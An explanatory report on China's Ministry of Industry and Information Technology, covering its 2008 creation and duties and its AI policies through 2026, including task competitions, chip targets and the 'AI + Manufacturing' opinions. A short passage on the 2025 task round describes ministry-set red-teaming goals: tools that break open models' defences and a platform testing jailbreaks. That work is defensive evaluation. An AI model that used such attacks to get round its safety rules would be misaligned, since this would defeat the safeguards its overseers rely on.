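# China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and its work on artificial intelligence

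## How the ministry was created in 2008 and what it is responsible for

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) is the part of China's central government that plans and regulates manufacturing, telecommunications, software and electronics. The national legislature approved its creation in March 2008, merging three government bodies with part of a fourth, and it formally opened that June. Its official list of duties does not mention artificial intelligence, but AI became one of its main tasks in the following decade, mostly because the ministry already oversaw the software and electronics industries, the telecoms networks and the factories that Chinese AI policy was meant to change.

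### How a Chinese ministry works

MIIT belongs to the State Council, China's central government, which the premier heads. The National People's Congress (NPC), the legislature, appoints ministers, or its Standing Committee does when the full congress is not sitting. The Standing Committee can also remove ministers, as it did with Li Lecheng, MIIT's fifth minister, on 6 November 2026, according to *全国人民代表大会常务委员会决定免职的名单* (2026) on the Quanzhou news site 泉州网. Vice ministers need only a State Council decision. *China's State Council appoints, removes officials* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports one round of these decisions, including the appointment of Yu Xiaohui as a vice minister of MIIT.

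The Communist Party runs each ministry through an internal committee called the Party leadership group. The group's secretary is normally also the minister, but the Party appoints the secretary and the legislature appoints the minister, sometimes months later. In between, the new secretary may already be in charge. When sources give different start dates for a minister, the dates often refer to different appointments. Yu's appointment involved a similar but shorter gap. *余晓晖出任工信部副部长* (2026), from the telecoms news site C114通信网, listed Yu among the ministry's leaders at meetings on 18 September, two days before the State Council's announcement.

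A ministry's powers depend on its duties provisions, the document that fixes its functions, internal departments and staff numbers. The Chinese name means "three determinations". *Eine neue Runde der Strukturreform des Staatsrats* (Liu, 2008) cites a newspaper report that most of the new ministries had six months after the 2008 vote to submit their provisions to the State Council. A department (*si* or *ju*) is a ministry's main internal division and is headed by a director-general.

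### The merger of March 2008

The restructuring began in October 2007, when the Party's general secretary, Hu Jintao, called for larger departments with combined functions. The Central Committee approved a draft plan on 27 February 2008, and State Councilor Hua Jianmin explained it to the NPC on 11 March. Delegates adopted it on 15 March, cutting the number of ministries and commissions from 28 to 27. Xinhua's *Highlights of institutional restructuring plan* (2008) lists official aims including bigger departments, stronger economic regulation and the integration of "information development and industrialization".

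The largest component of the new ministry was the Ministry of Information Industry, which was absorbed whole. The government had formed it in 1998 from the posts and telecommunications ministry and the electronics ministry, according to FAS's *Ministry of Information Industry*. By 2008 it regulated the telecoms carriers, set technical standards for computing, telecoms and the internet, and oversaw electronics manufacturing, according to Fierce Network's *China sets bigger role for comms ministry govt shake up*.

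MIIT took over the management of individual industries, such as chemicals, machinery, steel and non-ferrous metals, from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the State Council's economic planning agency. Liu notes that the NDRC had held this role only since 2003, when it inherited it from the State Economic and Trade Commission. MIIT also took over all the responsibilities of the defence-industry commission, COSTIND, except nuclear power management. Finally, it absorbed the State Council Informatization Office. "Informatization" is the official Chinese term for spreading digital technology through the economy and government.

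The plan dissolved COSTIND, the Ministry of Information Industry and the Informatization Office. Xinhua reported that a new state bureau for defence science, technology and industry took over COSTIND's work under MIIT, and that the State Tobacco Monopoly Administration also moved to MIIT.

MIIT was not given responsibility for nuclear power, post or broadcasting. Nuclear power management went to a new energy bureau under the NDRC, and the State Post Bureau, which had operated under the Ministry of Information Industry, went to the new Ministry of Transport. Broadcasting remained with the State Administration of Radio, Film and Television, which received separate duties provisions that July, available in translation as DigiChina's *Provisions on the Main Duties, Internal Organization, and Personnel Allotment* (2008). General descriptions of MIIT sometimes say wrongly that it regulates post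 and broadcasting, probably because its predecessor oversaw the post and because MIIT controls the radio spectrum that broadcasters use, which is separate from licensing or supervising them.

### From the vote to the formal launch

Li Yizhong became the first minister on 17 March 2008. He had chaired the state oil company Sinopec, then served as Party secretary of the commission that manages state-owned firms, then headed the work safety administration. Seven vice ministers followed on 24 March. A month later, MIIT was the only one of the five new ministries that had not opened. An insider at the old information ministry attributed the delay to the reform's ban on layoffs, which meant every senior official needed a post, according to Osamu Tanaka 田中's *政府機構改革の動向* (2008). The merging bodies also employed more people than the new ministry expected to have, about 1,000 compared with about 600,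 according to an estimate in Marbridge Daily's *MII Merger Plan Unveiled* (2008).

On 24 May, before the ministry formally opened, it announced with the NDRC and the Ministry of Finance that the telecoms industry would be restructured into three competitors of comparable strength, each with a licence for third-generation mobile service, according to Marbridge Daily's *Telecom Industry Restructuring Officially Underway* (2008). On 25 June the State Council approved a batch of provisions on duties, and MIIT formally started work on 29 June. The literature therefore gives both March and June as its founding date.

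MIIT's provisions (State Council General Office document 72 of 2008) set up 24 departments, which Tomohiro Sasaki 佐々木 (2009) sorts into three groups in *2008年国務院機構改革と大部門制の分析*. Twelve serve the whole ministry, including planning, industrial policy, science and technology, and small and medium-sized firms. Four deal with industry: raw materials, equipment, consumer goods, and the promotion of civil-military integration. Eight deal with information: electronics, software services, communications development, telecoms administration, communications security, radio, informatization, and information security coordination. The software department was new and was meant to develop the sector, according to Tanaka 田中 (2008) in *工業・情報化部の発足*. Tanaka gives the starting staff as 599, most of them from the old information ministry and nearly 100 from the NDRC. That is a small staff for a ministry covering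 almost all of Chinese manufacturing; the NDRC still had 1,029 posts after its losses.

At a conference on 2 July, Li Yizhong warned that the ministry's performance would affect the success of the whole reform and that the work carried some risk. The ministry's first priorities included restarting factories in the earthquake zone, securing communications for the Beijing Olympics, commercial trials of a domestically developed mobile standard, and the Shenzhou 7 crewed space flight.

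### What the NDRC handed over and what it kept

The NDRC was a natural target for the reform. Local governments were splitting projects into pieces small enough to escape its approval, as Weng, Yuan and Cheng (2008) described that March. The national auditor-general, Li Jinhua, publicly objected to letting the commission lead a reform that it needed more urgently than any other body. In April, outsiders still could not tell which powers it would give up. These were set out in its new duties provisions in August. Readers can compare the transferred and retained powers in the translation by the Japanese trade organisation JETRO, *国家発展改革委員会の主要職責、内設機構および人員編成の規定* (2008).

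| Field | Handed to MIIT | Kept by the NDRC |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial policy | Strategy for industry; plans and policies for individual sectors | Policy across sectors; fitting sector plans to the national plan |
| Standards | Guiding technical regulations and industry standards | None listed |
| Investment | Approving projects in industry, telecoms and informatization, within limits the State Council sets | Major construction projects, major foreign-funded projects, high-value projects |
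| High technology | Plans, policies and standards for biomedicine, new materials and similar fields | Overall strategy and major policies for high-tech industry |
| Equipment | Reviving equipment manufacturing; plans for major technical equipment | Coordinating the wider use of major equipment |
| Monitoring | Day-to-day operation of industry | The economy as a whole |
| Small firms | Guidance and support | None listed |

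MIIT also became responsible for smaller areas, such as rare earths, the salt industry, state medical reserves and China's obligations under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The car industry shows how the split worked in practice. MIIT took over industry standards and the admission of manufacturers and models to the market, and issued its first list of approved vehicles on 7 August. The NDRC kept approval of large investments. It was to raise the size above which projects needed national approval, but analysts expected most car plants to be large enough to need it. The car-news site Sohu Auto 搜狐汽车, in *职能详解 发改委工信部汽车管理职能界清* (2008), reported that the NDRC had abolished its industry department but kept three of the department's officials, two of them as heads of a new "industry coordination" department. For AI, the important rows of the table are investment and high technology, where the NDRC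 kept a claim on the biggest projects and on overall strategy, although MIIT was to write the sector plans.

### The argument for the merger, and the objections

Wang Xudong, the outgoing information minister, expected that combining industry and information in one ministry would reduce duplication and simplify supervision. Pan Chenglie of Tsinghua University gave an economic reason in the South China Morning Post's *New industry ministry comes up short*, arguing that China could not upgrade its manufacturing, which he called the largest in the world, without up-to-date information technology.

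The idea behind this was older. In the 1990s the Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, ran many articles predicting that an information economy would replace the industrial one, much as the American sociologist Daniel Bell had forecast. *Information Society with Chinese Characteristics* (Hong, 2008) reviewed about 1,000 of the newspaper's articles and traced a turn away from that view. About half of China's workers still farmed, and industrialization was unfinished. The Party's 2002 congress decided to industrialize and develop an information economy at the same time, using information technology to strengthen traditional industry. Hong translates this strategy as "neo-industrialisation", though "new industrialization" is more usual in English. MIIT now places most of its AI work under this official programme.

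Critics at the time mostly complained that the merger left out broadcasting, which was under a separate regulator. Zeng Huiming, who headed a trade magazine, said this would make it harder to bring the internet, telecoms and television together. Xiong Wenzhao, a professor of public administration, called the plan a compromise among bureaucrats and attributed the omission to the Party's propaganda apparatus, which treats the media as its own domain. MIIT's duties include promoting the integration of telecoms, broadcasting and computer networks, but it has no authority over broadcasting.

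A super-ministry makes sense if it brings conflicting interests together and forces them to settle. In Sasaki's view, MIIT's industrial and information departments had little to settle, and the industrial ones had joined the ministry because they had nowhere else to go. The choice of vice ministers fits this view, since they came from the old information ministry, the defence industry, the NDRC, the Informatization Office and the car industry (Miao Wei, who became the second minister in 2010). This is a persuasive account of the ministry in 2008, but Sasaki also thought MIIT might be a transitional body that would be abolished as the state withdrew from running companies. Instead it grew. China Policy's *industry ministry sets up high-tech department for future industries* notes that in 2023 the leadership assigned it further functions from the Ministry of Science and Technology. Its combination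 of departments, which looked arbitrary in 2008, also turned out to suit AI, which needs chips, software, networks and industrial customers together.

### The duties that later brought in AI

The ministry's budget for 2022, translated by CSET (2022), a research centre at Georgetown University, lists fifteen duties, several of which cover AI without naming it. MIIT writes development plans and policies for industry and telecoms and drafts technical standards. It promotes the software industry, information services and "emerging industries", carries out major national science and technology projects, and helps turn research results into products. It plans the public telecoms networks and the internet, supervises the market for telecoms and information services, and allocates radio spectrum.

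The budget list repeats the investment powers that MIIT took over from the NDRC. MIIT gives opinions on the scale and direction of investment in its industries and on the use of central government construction funds, and it approves projects within the limits of its authority. The list also includes "macro-guidance" of small and medium-sized firms, which involves drafting support policies with other agencies and resolving major problems. These powers are mostly for promoting industry. MIIT's supervisory powers are mainly in telecoms and the internet, where companies need its permission to operate.

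The ministry's defence work came from COSTIND. The first of its fifteen duties includes building a weapons research and production system that combines military and civilian industry. The separate bureau under the ministry handles most of the administration of defence production, while MIIT's own department worked on links between the two sectors. The ministry's personnel and education department also took over seven universities from COSTIND: Beihang University, Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Institute of Technology, Harbin Engineering University, Northwestern Polytechnical University, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, and Nanjing University of Science and Technology. These universities, known as the "seven sons of national defense", give the ministry its own source of engineers and research, which is unusual for an industrial ministry.

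### The 2015 transfer to the internet regulator

In 2008 MIIT's fifteen duties included coordinating informatization across the whole government and coordinating national information security. In 2015 the central office that controls government staffing and functions moved both duties to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content and data and was also the office of a Party leading group on these matters. The budget document still prints the original list, followed by the changes.

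The 2015 change took away MIIT's role as coordinator of other ministries, but MIIT still makes its own rules in areas that border directly on the CAC's. It manages the internet industry, including the mobile internet, controls entry to the telecoms market and coordinates the building of networks. It also writes the security plans, policies and standards for telecoms networks, the internet and industrial control systems. It sets rules for the data that telecoms and internet networks hold, handles emergencies on those networks, and organises security assessments of new technologies and lines of business in its sector.

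## 2010 to 2022: AI enters industrial policy under Miao Wei and Xiao Yaqing

Miao Wei was minister from December 2010 until the summer of 2020, far longer than anyone else has held the post. He was an engineer from the car industry who had run Dongfeng, then China's second-largest carmaker, and turned its heavy losses into profits, partly through alliances with Nissan and PSA Peugeot Citroën. He then served as Party secretary of Wuhan and joined MIIT as a vice minister in 2008. AI entered the ministry's plans while he was minister, at first as one of several technologies for improving factories and from 2017 as an industry with its own targets.

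### Made in China 2025

The State Council issued Made in China 2025, a ten-year plan for manufacturing, in May 2015. MIIT had organized the drafting together with the Chinese Academy of Engineering and about twenty other official bodies. According to The Asia Group's *A Scorecard for Made in China 2025* (2025), the aim was to move from cheap, low-quality goods to high technology, reduce reliance on the West and narrow the gap with the United States. The first of the plan's three deadlines was 2025.

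In June 2015 the State Council set up a leading group under Vice Premier Ma Kai to carry out the plan. MIIT housed the group's office and Miao was a deputy head, so his personal role in this policy is on record. MIIT's later AI plans carry only the ministry's name.

The plan's main direction was intelligent manufacturing, the use of sensors, connected machines and software to monitor and adjust factory production. Pilot projects were to cut operating costs, production times and defect rates by 30% by 2020 and by 50% by 2025. The *Roadmap of Major Technical Domains for Made in China 2025*, a technical document from the same year translated by CSET, added targets for semiconductors, telecoms, software and manufacturing equipment, all meant to make China more self-sufficient. These documents already covered most of what MIIT later promoted as AI policy, including chips, industrial software and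 robots.

### The national AI plan of July 2017

China introduced a plan specifically for AI in May 2016, as part of "Internet Plus", a campaign to spread internet technology through the economy. The NDRC, the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST), MIIT and the CAC wrote it together. They wanted China's AI technology and industry to be level with the rest of the world by 2018, according to China Daily's *China unveils three-year program for artificial intelligence growth* (2016).

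The State Council's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan followed in July 2017 and covered a much longer period. The text, available in English as DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), sets out three stages. By 2020 China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries and have a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan. The industry was to pass 400 billion yuan by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030, when China would be the world's main centre of AI innovation.

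MIIT did not lead this plan. A leading group on science and technology reform handled overall coordination, while MOST housed the office responsible for implementation and ran the major research programmes. The chapter on organisation names no other ministry, only "relevant departments". MIIT's role therefore came from its existing duties, above all developing the industry and getting factories to use the technology.

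New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* points out that China's technology companies had been investing in AI well before the government set targets. Official interest grew quickly after the plan, and Xi Jinping mentioned AI in his report to the Party congress in October 2017. But the AI industry's growth after 2017 is weak evidence that the plans worked, because much of it would probably have happened anyway.

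### The Three-Year Action Plan, 2018 to 2020

MIIT issued its own plan in December 2017, five months after the State Council's national AI plan. The Three-Year Action Plan for Promoting the Development of a New Generation Artificial Intelligence Industry cites the State Council's plan and Made in China 2025 as its basis. It focuses on applying AI, above all in manufacturing. The full text, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), sets four tasks: developing products, strengthening the hardware and software they depend on, extending intelligent manufacturing, and building shared resources such as training data, standards, testing services and networks.

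The plan names eight groups of products: connected vehicles, service robots, drones, medical imaging systems, video identification, voice systems, translation and smart home goods. It lists sensors, neural network chips and open-source development platforms as the hardware and software foundations. Many of the targets are numerical, which is unusual for an AI policy document of that time. For example, it specifies chip performance in TFLOPS, or trillions of calculations per second.

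| Area | Target for 2020 |
|---|---|
| Medical imaging | Detect over 95% of common diseases of six types, including brain, lung and eye; under 1% false negatives and under 5% false positives |
| Face recognition | In complex moving scenes, detect over 97% of faces and identify over 90% correctly |
| Voice systems | 96% average accuracy in Chinese; over 92% from five metres away; over 90% in recognising what the user wants |
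| Translation | Over 85% accuracy between Chinese and English |
| Drones | Camera stabilisers precise to 0.005 degrees; obstacle avoidance in all directions |
| Smart televisions | Over 90% of the television market |
| Cloud chips | 128 TFLOPS at 16-bit precision; over 1 TFLOPS per watt |
| Acoustic sensors | Signal-to-noise ratio of 70 dB and overload point of 135 dB, in mass production |
| Industrial vision | 90% recognition accuracy on the factory floor |
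| Digital workshops | Operating costs and product development times each down 20% |

The accuracy targets are imprecise because the plan does not name a test for them. A speech system that scores 96% on clean recordings may do much worse in a noisy room. The medical targets are also hard to reconcile with each other. On the usual definition, a false-negative rate below 1% means detecting more than 99% of cases, which would make the 95% target redundant.

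The plan came with little new money. It drew on existing funds for industrial upgrading and on national research programmes, and it encouraged local governments to invest more. MIIT also wanted to bring AI equipment into a scheme that subsidises insurance premiums for newly developed machinery, to reduce buyers' risk. Provinces then issued their own documents. For example, Jiangsu's economic and information technology commission issued measures in May 2018 that cite both the national plan and MIIT's.

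### Whether the targets were met

No official target-by-target assessment of the 2020 goals is available. The best indirect evidence is MIIT's *2021年人工智能产业创新任务揭榜挂帅申报指南* (2021), a list of AI tasks with targets for 2023. It raised the targets for voice systems from 96% to 98% for general accuracy in Chinese, from 92% to 95% for distant speech, and from 90% to 95% for recognising what the user wants. The ministry would probably not have raised them if companies had been far from meeting the old ones.

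MIIT's chip targets barely changed in 2021. The ministry again asked for a cloud chip for training AI systems that could reach 128 TFLOPS at 16-bit precision, now with power consumption of up to 400 watts. At that limit, the chip would deliver 0.32 TFLOPS per watt, about a third of the efficiency the ministry had wanted by 2020. The acoustic sensor targets were also unchanged.

The ministry repeated the chip target, but this does not prove that China missed it. Huawei's Ascend 910, launched in 2019, had a stated performance of 256 TFLOPS, twice the target, at 310 watts, somewhat below the efficiency goal. But the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the chip, and US export controls cut off that supply in September 2020. The ministry may have wanted more companies to reach this level, or wanted chips that China could still get made. The evidence supports real progress in speech and a more doubtful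 result in chips, but is inconclusive for most of the other targets.

### The open task competition

In November 2018 MIIT launched its first open task competition for AI, turning the action plan into a list of tasks that companies and institutes could apply to carry out. The Chinese name for this format, *jiebang guashuai*, roughly means taking down a posted notice and taking command of the job. CSET's *Work Plan Unveiling the Key Tasks for Innovation* describes the document as one of China's earliest national industrial policies for AI.

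The ministry set the tasks itself, in 16 specific fields and a seventeenth for anything else important. Each field had work to be done and results expected by 2020. Most of the targets came straight from the action plan, but a few were more cautious. For cars, the ministry asked for conditional automation, in which a driver must be ready to take over, and for self-driving chips that would narrow the gap with the best foreign ones.

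Companies, universities, research institutes and other legal entities could apply, alone or as a consortium. The work plan required them to own the intellectual property in their product and to promise to finish on time. They also needed a recommendation from a provincial industry department, a centrally owned state company or an AI industry association, which ranked its candidates in order of preference.

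Selection then took place in two rounds:

1. Experts and testing bodies reviewed the applications and visited the applicants. They looked at technical level, capacity to innovate, potential and product figures, and also at how the projects were spread across regions. The ministry normally admitted no more than five applicants in each subfield.
2. After finishing the work, participants could ask for an evaluation. Qualified outside organisations tested the results against the targets, and the ministry normally named no more than three winners in each subfield.

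Winners received "priority promotion and support". The work plan names no prize or grant, though it encourages local governments to favour participants with funds and projects. MIIT itself offered mostly recognition, which can still be valuable to a Chinese company seeking customers or local government help. The design cost the ministry little and let it compare several teams on the same problem. But companies had to pay for the work first, which favoured those that already had money and a nearly finished product.

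The results are also hard for outsiders to judge. Applicants reported their current performance and 2020 goals on a form and explained the test conditions behind each figure. According to the form, these figures would not be published and were only for the experts and testing bodies. A list of winners therefore shows who passed, but not by how much or on what test.

On 27 December 2018, MIIT's annual work conference adopted the competition as a task for 2019. China Electronics News' *2019年全国工业和信息化工作会议报道·热点解读* (2018) gave the reason that Chinese AI was "top-heavy", strong in applications and weak in the algorithms, chips and components underneath. The newspaper belongs to the ministry's own system, so this is close to an official explanation. Its report attributes the decision to the conference and does not mention Miao. AI was a small item at that meeting. The programme for 2019 had eight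 areas of work, and the competition took up one sentence in the third, on intelligent manufacturing. MIIT was still using the format in 2025, when its *关于开展2025年人工智能产业及赋能新型工业化创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2025) invited applications for a new round.

### The AI pilot zones

While the competition supported individual projects, MIIT's pilot zones were meant to develop AI across a whole city or district. The first began on 21 May 2019 in Pudong, the part of Shanghai that includes the Zhangjiang technology park. Xinhua's *Shanghai building China's first pilot zone for AI application* (2019) lists its three tasks as building a cluster of core AI companies, promoting the use of AI, and setting up services to support innovation. China Daily's *Pudong to build AI pilot area* (2019) reports that the zone was also to try out standards and arrangements for trading intellectual property, and to open test sites for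 new applications.

Four days later Shanghai launched another AI zone with almost the same name, this time with the science minister, Wang Zhigang. *Shanghai National Pilot Area for the Innovative Development of New-generation AI Launched* (Information Office of Shanghai Municipality, 2019) covers this second zone, which belonged to MOST's programme. The 2017 plan had divided the work so loosely that each ministry could start its own programme in the same city in the same week.

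Pilot zone status brought at least one advantage. In the 2023 task round, a province could normally recommend up to 15 projects in each field. MIIT's *关于组织开展2023年未来产业创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2023) let each of the eleven pilot zones recommend three more outside the province's quota.

### Xiao Yaqing, 2020 to 2022

Xiao Yaqing took over from Miao in 2020, becoming secretary of MIIT's Party leadership group in July and minister about a month later, according to China Daily (2022). He had spent years in the aluminium industry, then headed the commission that manages state-owned companies and, from 2019, the State Administration for Market Regulation.

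In late 2021 MIIT published three five-year plans, two of them jointly with other agencies. All three mention AI, mostly in lists with cloud computing, big data and 5G. The software plan set a target of more than 14 trillion yuan in industry revenue by 2025. The robot plan set targets of over 20% annual revenue growth and twice as many robots per factory worker. The smart manufacturing plan called for 70% of larger manufacturers to have basic digital and networked operations by 2025, and for more than 500 demonstration factories. Companies could meet most of these goals with ordinary automation and software.

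The 2021 task round was much more directly about AI. Its 17 fields included large pre-trained models, the type of system behind today's chatbots, a year before ChatGPT made them famous. Applicants had to build a model with at least 100 billion parameters that could handle multilingual text, speech, images and video, and apply it in fields such as industry, medicine and finance. Another task was to build a platform for testing AI security. The platform could qualify by detecting at least three ways in which a model leaks data, or by running at least ten kinds of digital attack and two physical ones that try to fool a system such as face recognition. Neither field was among the 2018 tasks in this form. The ministry's experts had clearly noticed where the technology was going, though no evidence connects the choice to Xiao personally.

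Xiao's term is better known for a campaign against internet companies. In July 2021 MIIT began a six-month drive against practices that disturbed the market, harmed users, endangered data or broke licensing rules. The best-known target was link blocking. Alibaba and Tencent had made it difficult to open each other's services from their own apps, and in September the ministry told the big platforms to stop. The campaign relied on MIIT's authority over internet services and had very little to do with AI. Competition cases belonged to the market regulator, which had fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan that April. At the end of the year the CAC led the release of rules on recommendation algorithms, the closest thing to AI regulation at the time, which MIIT and two other agencies co-signed.

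TechNode's *Head of China’s MIIT placed under investigation by corruption watchdog* (2022) credits Xiao with pushing a project to build data centres in western China for users in the east. The project mattered for AI, which needs a great deal of computing power. The NDRC led it and MIIT was one of several partners, so Xiao's own contribution is hard to isolate.

The Party's anti-corruption commission announced on 28 July 2022 that it was investigating Xiao. On 19 December it accused him of taking large cash bribes and accepting banquet invitations that might have affected his official duties, according to Caixin's *China’s Former Industry Minister Expelled From Communist Party* (2022). The Party expelled him, and the authorities removed him from public office, lowered his official rank and told him to retire, according to the official statement reported in China Daily's *Ex-minister expelled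 from Party, dismissed from post* (2022).

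## 2022 to 2026: large models, standards and AI in factories under Jin Zhuanglong and Li Lecheng

Jin Zhuanglong took over from Xiao Yaqing in the summer of 2022, first as secretary of the Party leadership group and from September as minister. He was an aerospace engineer who had chaired the state aircraft maker COMAC. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three months after he became minister, and Chinese developers released 64 large models between January and July 2023. MIIT's AI policy turned towards these models and towards "future industries", the official name for technologies that the government expects to grow into large businesses.

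### The 2023 task round and humanoid robots

In 2023 MIIT applied its open task competition to future industries, with 52 tasks in four tracks: the metaverse (shared virtual worlds), humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and general AI, according to 中国电子报 (China Electronics News, 2024). The newspaper uses "general AI" for systems such as ChatGPT, a much lower standard than the human-level AI that the English term often means. Large models and humanoid robots became lasting parts of the ministry's AI programme. The metaverse appears in neither its 2025 AI task list nor its main AI policy of 2026.

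MIIT also published guiding opinions on humanoid robots in November 2023. They divide the technology into a "brain" that understands and plans, a "cerebellum" that controls movement, and the limbs. China was to mass-produce complete robots by 2025 and have a secure supply chain for them by 2027. By July 2026 it had more than 140 makers of humanoid robots and over 400 products, according to Vice Minister Ke Jixin, as reported by the technology news site 钛媒体 (2026). These figures do not measure how many robots do useful work.

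The newspaper's account of the 2023 round comes from CCID, a research institute under MIIT. CCID counted 188 Chinese large models by November 2023, 27 of them general-purpose, and warned that many developers were training near-identical models on the same public English data. Most traditional industries were still running small AI pilots, and China's top manufacturers used AI much less than those in Europe and the United States. Factories that had tried large models mainly used them to help with design, predict quality and maintain equipment. CCID has no obvious reason to understate the ministry's success, so its assessment is a useful baseline for judging the much higher figures MIIT published later.

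CCID recommended vouchers to help companies pay for computing power and events to match AI developers with manufacturers. Both are now ministry policy. CCID also suggested registering the training of models above a certain size to limit duplication, but the ministry's 2026 policy does not include this.

### The 2024 standards guide

In June 2024 MIIT, together with the CAC, the NDRC and the national standards agency, completed a seven-part guide to the AI standards that China should write. The guide, *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), set three targets for 2026: more than 50 new national and industry standards, more than 1,000 companies helping to promote and apply standards, and Chinese participation in at least 20 international standards.

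| Part | Main subjects |
|---|---|
| Common foundations | Terms, system architecture, testing, management, environmental effects |
| Technical support | Data services, chips, sensors, computing centres, development software |
| Key technologies | Machine learning, large models, speech, vision, agents, AI in robots |
| Products and services | Robots, vehicles, mobile devices, digital humans |
| New industrialization | AI from product design to factory management |
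| Other industries | Cities, farming, energy, finance, education, healthcare, transport |
| Safety and governance | Safety and security over a system's whole life; ethics |

The safety part covers data, algorithms, models, networks, testing and the labelling of AI content. The governance items are robustness, reliability, traceability, fairness, explainability and ethics review. The guide has no category for loss of human control over AI or for AI helping people build weapons, two of the main concerns in international debates on AI safety.

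The guide also sets no pass marks, because it is meant to set out which standards the technical committees should write. Most Chinese standards are voluntary unless a law or regulation makes them binding, and the agencies only promise to "guide" companies to comply. The guide's practical effect depends on the later standards and on whether regulators or large customers require them.

### Li Lecheng and the 2025 training-chip task

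Li Lecheng became Party secretary of MIIT in February 2025 and minister in April, according to the news site 凤凰网 (2026). He had spent most of his career in Hubei, where he headed the province's development commission and later the city of Xiangyang. He was governor of Liaoning immediately before joining the ministry.

The 2025 task round had 53 defined tasks and an open category. The first task was a chip for training large models. MIIT wanted advances in design, manufacturing and packaging, and set these targets for 2027:

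- The chip should work with the main software frameworks and at least 90% of large models.
- Its performance at half precision, meaning with 16-bit numbers, should reach at least 90% of that of "internationally advanced" training chips.

The ministry had asked for a fixed 128 TFLOPS in 2017 and 2021. A relative target is more demanding because it rises whenever foreign companies improve their products, but this one is vague because the ministry names no chip for comparison. Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, has a stated half-precision performance of about 990 TFLOPS, and the later B200 about 2,250. A Chinese chip would need roughly 890 TFLOPS to meet the target against the H100 and 2,025 against the B200, and the best foreign chips will be faster by 2027.

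Such a target can give competing teams a common goal and bring chip designers together with manufacturers and packaging firms. But Chinese companies would still lack the advanced manufacturing equipment and memory that US export controls keep from them. The task also sets no price or production volume, so a team could meet it with a few expensive chips while Chinese AI developers remained short of chips.

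Peak speed is also only part of what matters in training. Large models train on thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, so memory and connections can hold back a fast chip. The task asks for better memory bandwidth and capacity but gives no figures. Two other tasks deal with the wider system:

- An operating system should run clusters of 100,000 chips, support at least five types of chip and keep average utilisation above 95%. This presumably counts chips that have work assigned, since large training runs usually get far less than 95% of a chip's theoretical speed.
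- A conversion tool should move models between at least five types of chip with no more than a 1% loss of accuracy.

These tasks suggest that the ministry expects Chinese developers to use a mix of domestic chips for some time, rather than a single replacement for Nvidia's.

Four tasks concern security. One is to build a tool that can break through the defences of open models in at least 80% of attempts, then strengthen those defences enough to cut the success rate of unfamiliar attacks by more than 80%. This must not reduce the model's professional performance by more than 3%. Another is to build a testing platform that covers at least ten types of attack, including "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. The 2021 round already included a task for an AI security platform, so this work predates both Jin and Li.

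### The "AI + manufacturing" opinions

The main AI policy of Li's term came out on 7 January 2026. MIIT issued it with seven other agencies: the CAC, the NDRC, the education and commerce ministries, the commission for state-owned companies, the market regulator and the National Data Administration. MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) carry out, for manufacturing, a broader "AI+" policy that the State Council had issued in August 2025. The targets for 2027 are:

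- three to five general-purpose large models in deep use in manufacturing, plus specialised models for every industry
- 1,000 high-level industrial agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence
- 100 high-quality industrial datasets
- 500 typical applications in wide use
- 1,000 benchmark companies for others to learn from
- two or three companies with global influence that dominate their ecosystems.

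Most of these targets are numbers of things that officials can select or publish. None sets how much AI should raise output, reduce defects or save energy across manufacturing. Officials could report 1,000 benchmark companies without showing that other companies had learned anything from them.

The passage on chips covers high-end training chips, chips for running models on devices, AI servers, fast connections and operating systems for computing centres. It has no performance targets, so the 2025 task round is the better guide to what the ministry wants from chip companies. The agencies also plan a platform to monitor computing power and direct it to users across the country.

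The policy gives more attention to agents than earlier MIIT plans did. The agencies want common protocols, app stores for agents, practical guidelines for companies, and research on planning and coordination. They also intend to sort agents into categories and risk levels, and to explore ways to register them, check their identity and control what they can access. These plans could become the basis of real controls, but the policy does not yet define the risk levels or require companies to register agents.

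The agencies call for safety work on detecting deepfakes, protecting training data and industrial algorithms, and reducing hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. MIIT is to develop standards for risk levels, evaluation and emergency response in its own sector, and guidelines for reporting and sharing information about AI risks. An appendix encourages manufacturers to test large models regularly, filter inputs and outputs, and check their suppliers' security. It also refers to existing legal duties under data and cybersecurity laws. Most of the measures specific to AI use words such as "encourage" and "support" and carry no penalties.

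The rest of the appendix gives companies practical advice. They should first assess how digital their operations are, then choose a use for AI and decide how to measure success, for example by counting missed warnings and false alarms in a system that warns of equipment faults. A company should generally try better prompts and give a model access to its own documents before paying to retrain the model. For defect inspection, it can adapt an existing model with a small set of labelled examples. This advice is sensible for a factory with little AI experience, and probably more useful to it than the national targets.

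A second appendix has separate guidance for industries from steel to software. Steelmakers, for example, are to use models to adjust production settings, predict product quality and trace defects. Drug companies are to use models to find candidate medicines and plan how to make those medicines.

The policy relies on existing funding, local vouchers for computing and models, and the national AI investment fund, and does not state a budget. It also warns against "rat race" competition, in which too many companies crowd into the same business. This warning is in tension with the pressure on local governments to support their own AI companies.

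In the same week, MIIT released a plan to combine AI with the industrial internet, the networks that connect machines, sensors and factory software. It calls for network upgrades at at least 50,000 companies by 2028 and datasets in 20 key industries, according to Xinhua's *China unveils plan to deepen integration of industrial internet, AI* (2026). The two policies complement each other because AI needs data from machines to be of much use in factories.

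### What the 2026 figures count

In July 2026 Ke Jixin put China's core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan and the number of AI companies at over 6,200. In October Wei Wei, who heads MIIT's science and technology department, said the 1.2 trillion yuan figure was an estimate for 2025 (陈, 2026, *去年AI核心产业规模超万亿元，工信部：让更多智能好物摆上货架*). Wei put the number of companies at more than 6,600 at the end of June, before Ke's speech, so the difference between the two counts is not growth between July and October.

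The estimate is three times the State Council's 2017 target for 2025 and above its target for 2030. It is 2.4 times CCID's figure of 500 billion yuan for 2023. Demand for AI grew quickly in those two years, but part of the increase could come from a wider definition of the "core" industry. Neither official said which products or companies the estimate includes.

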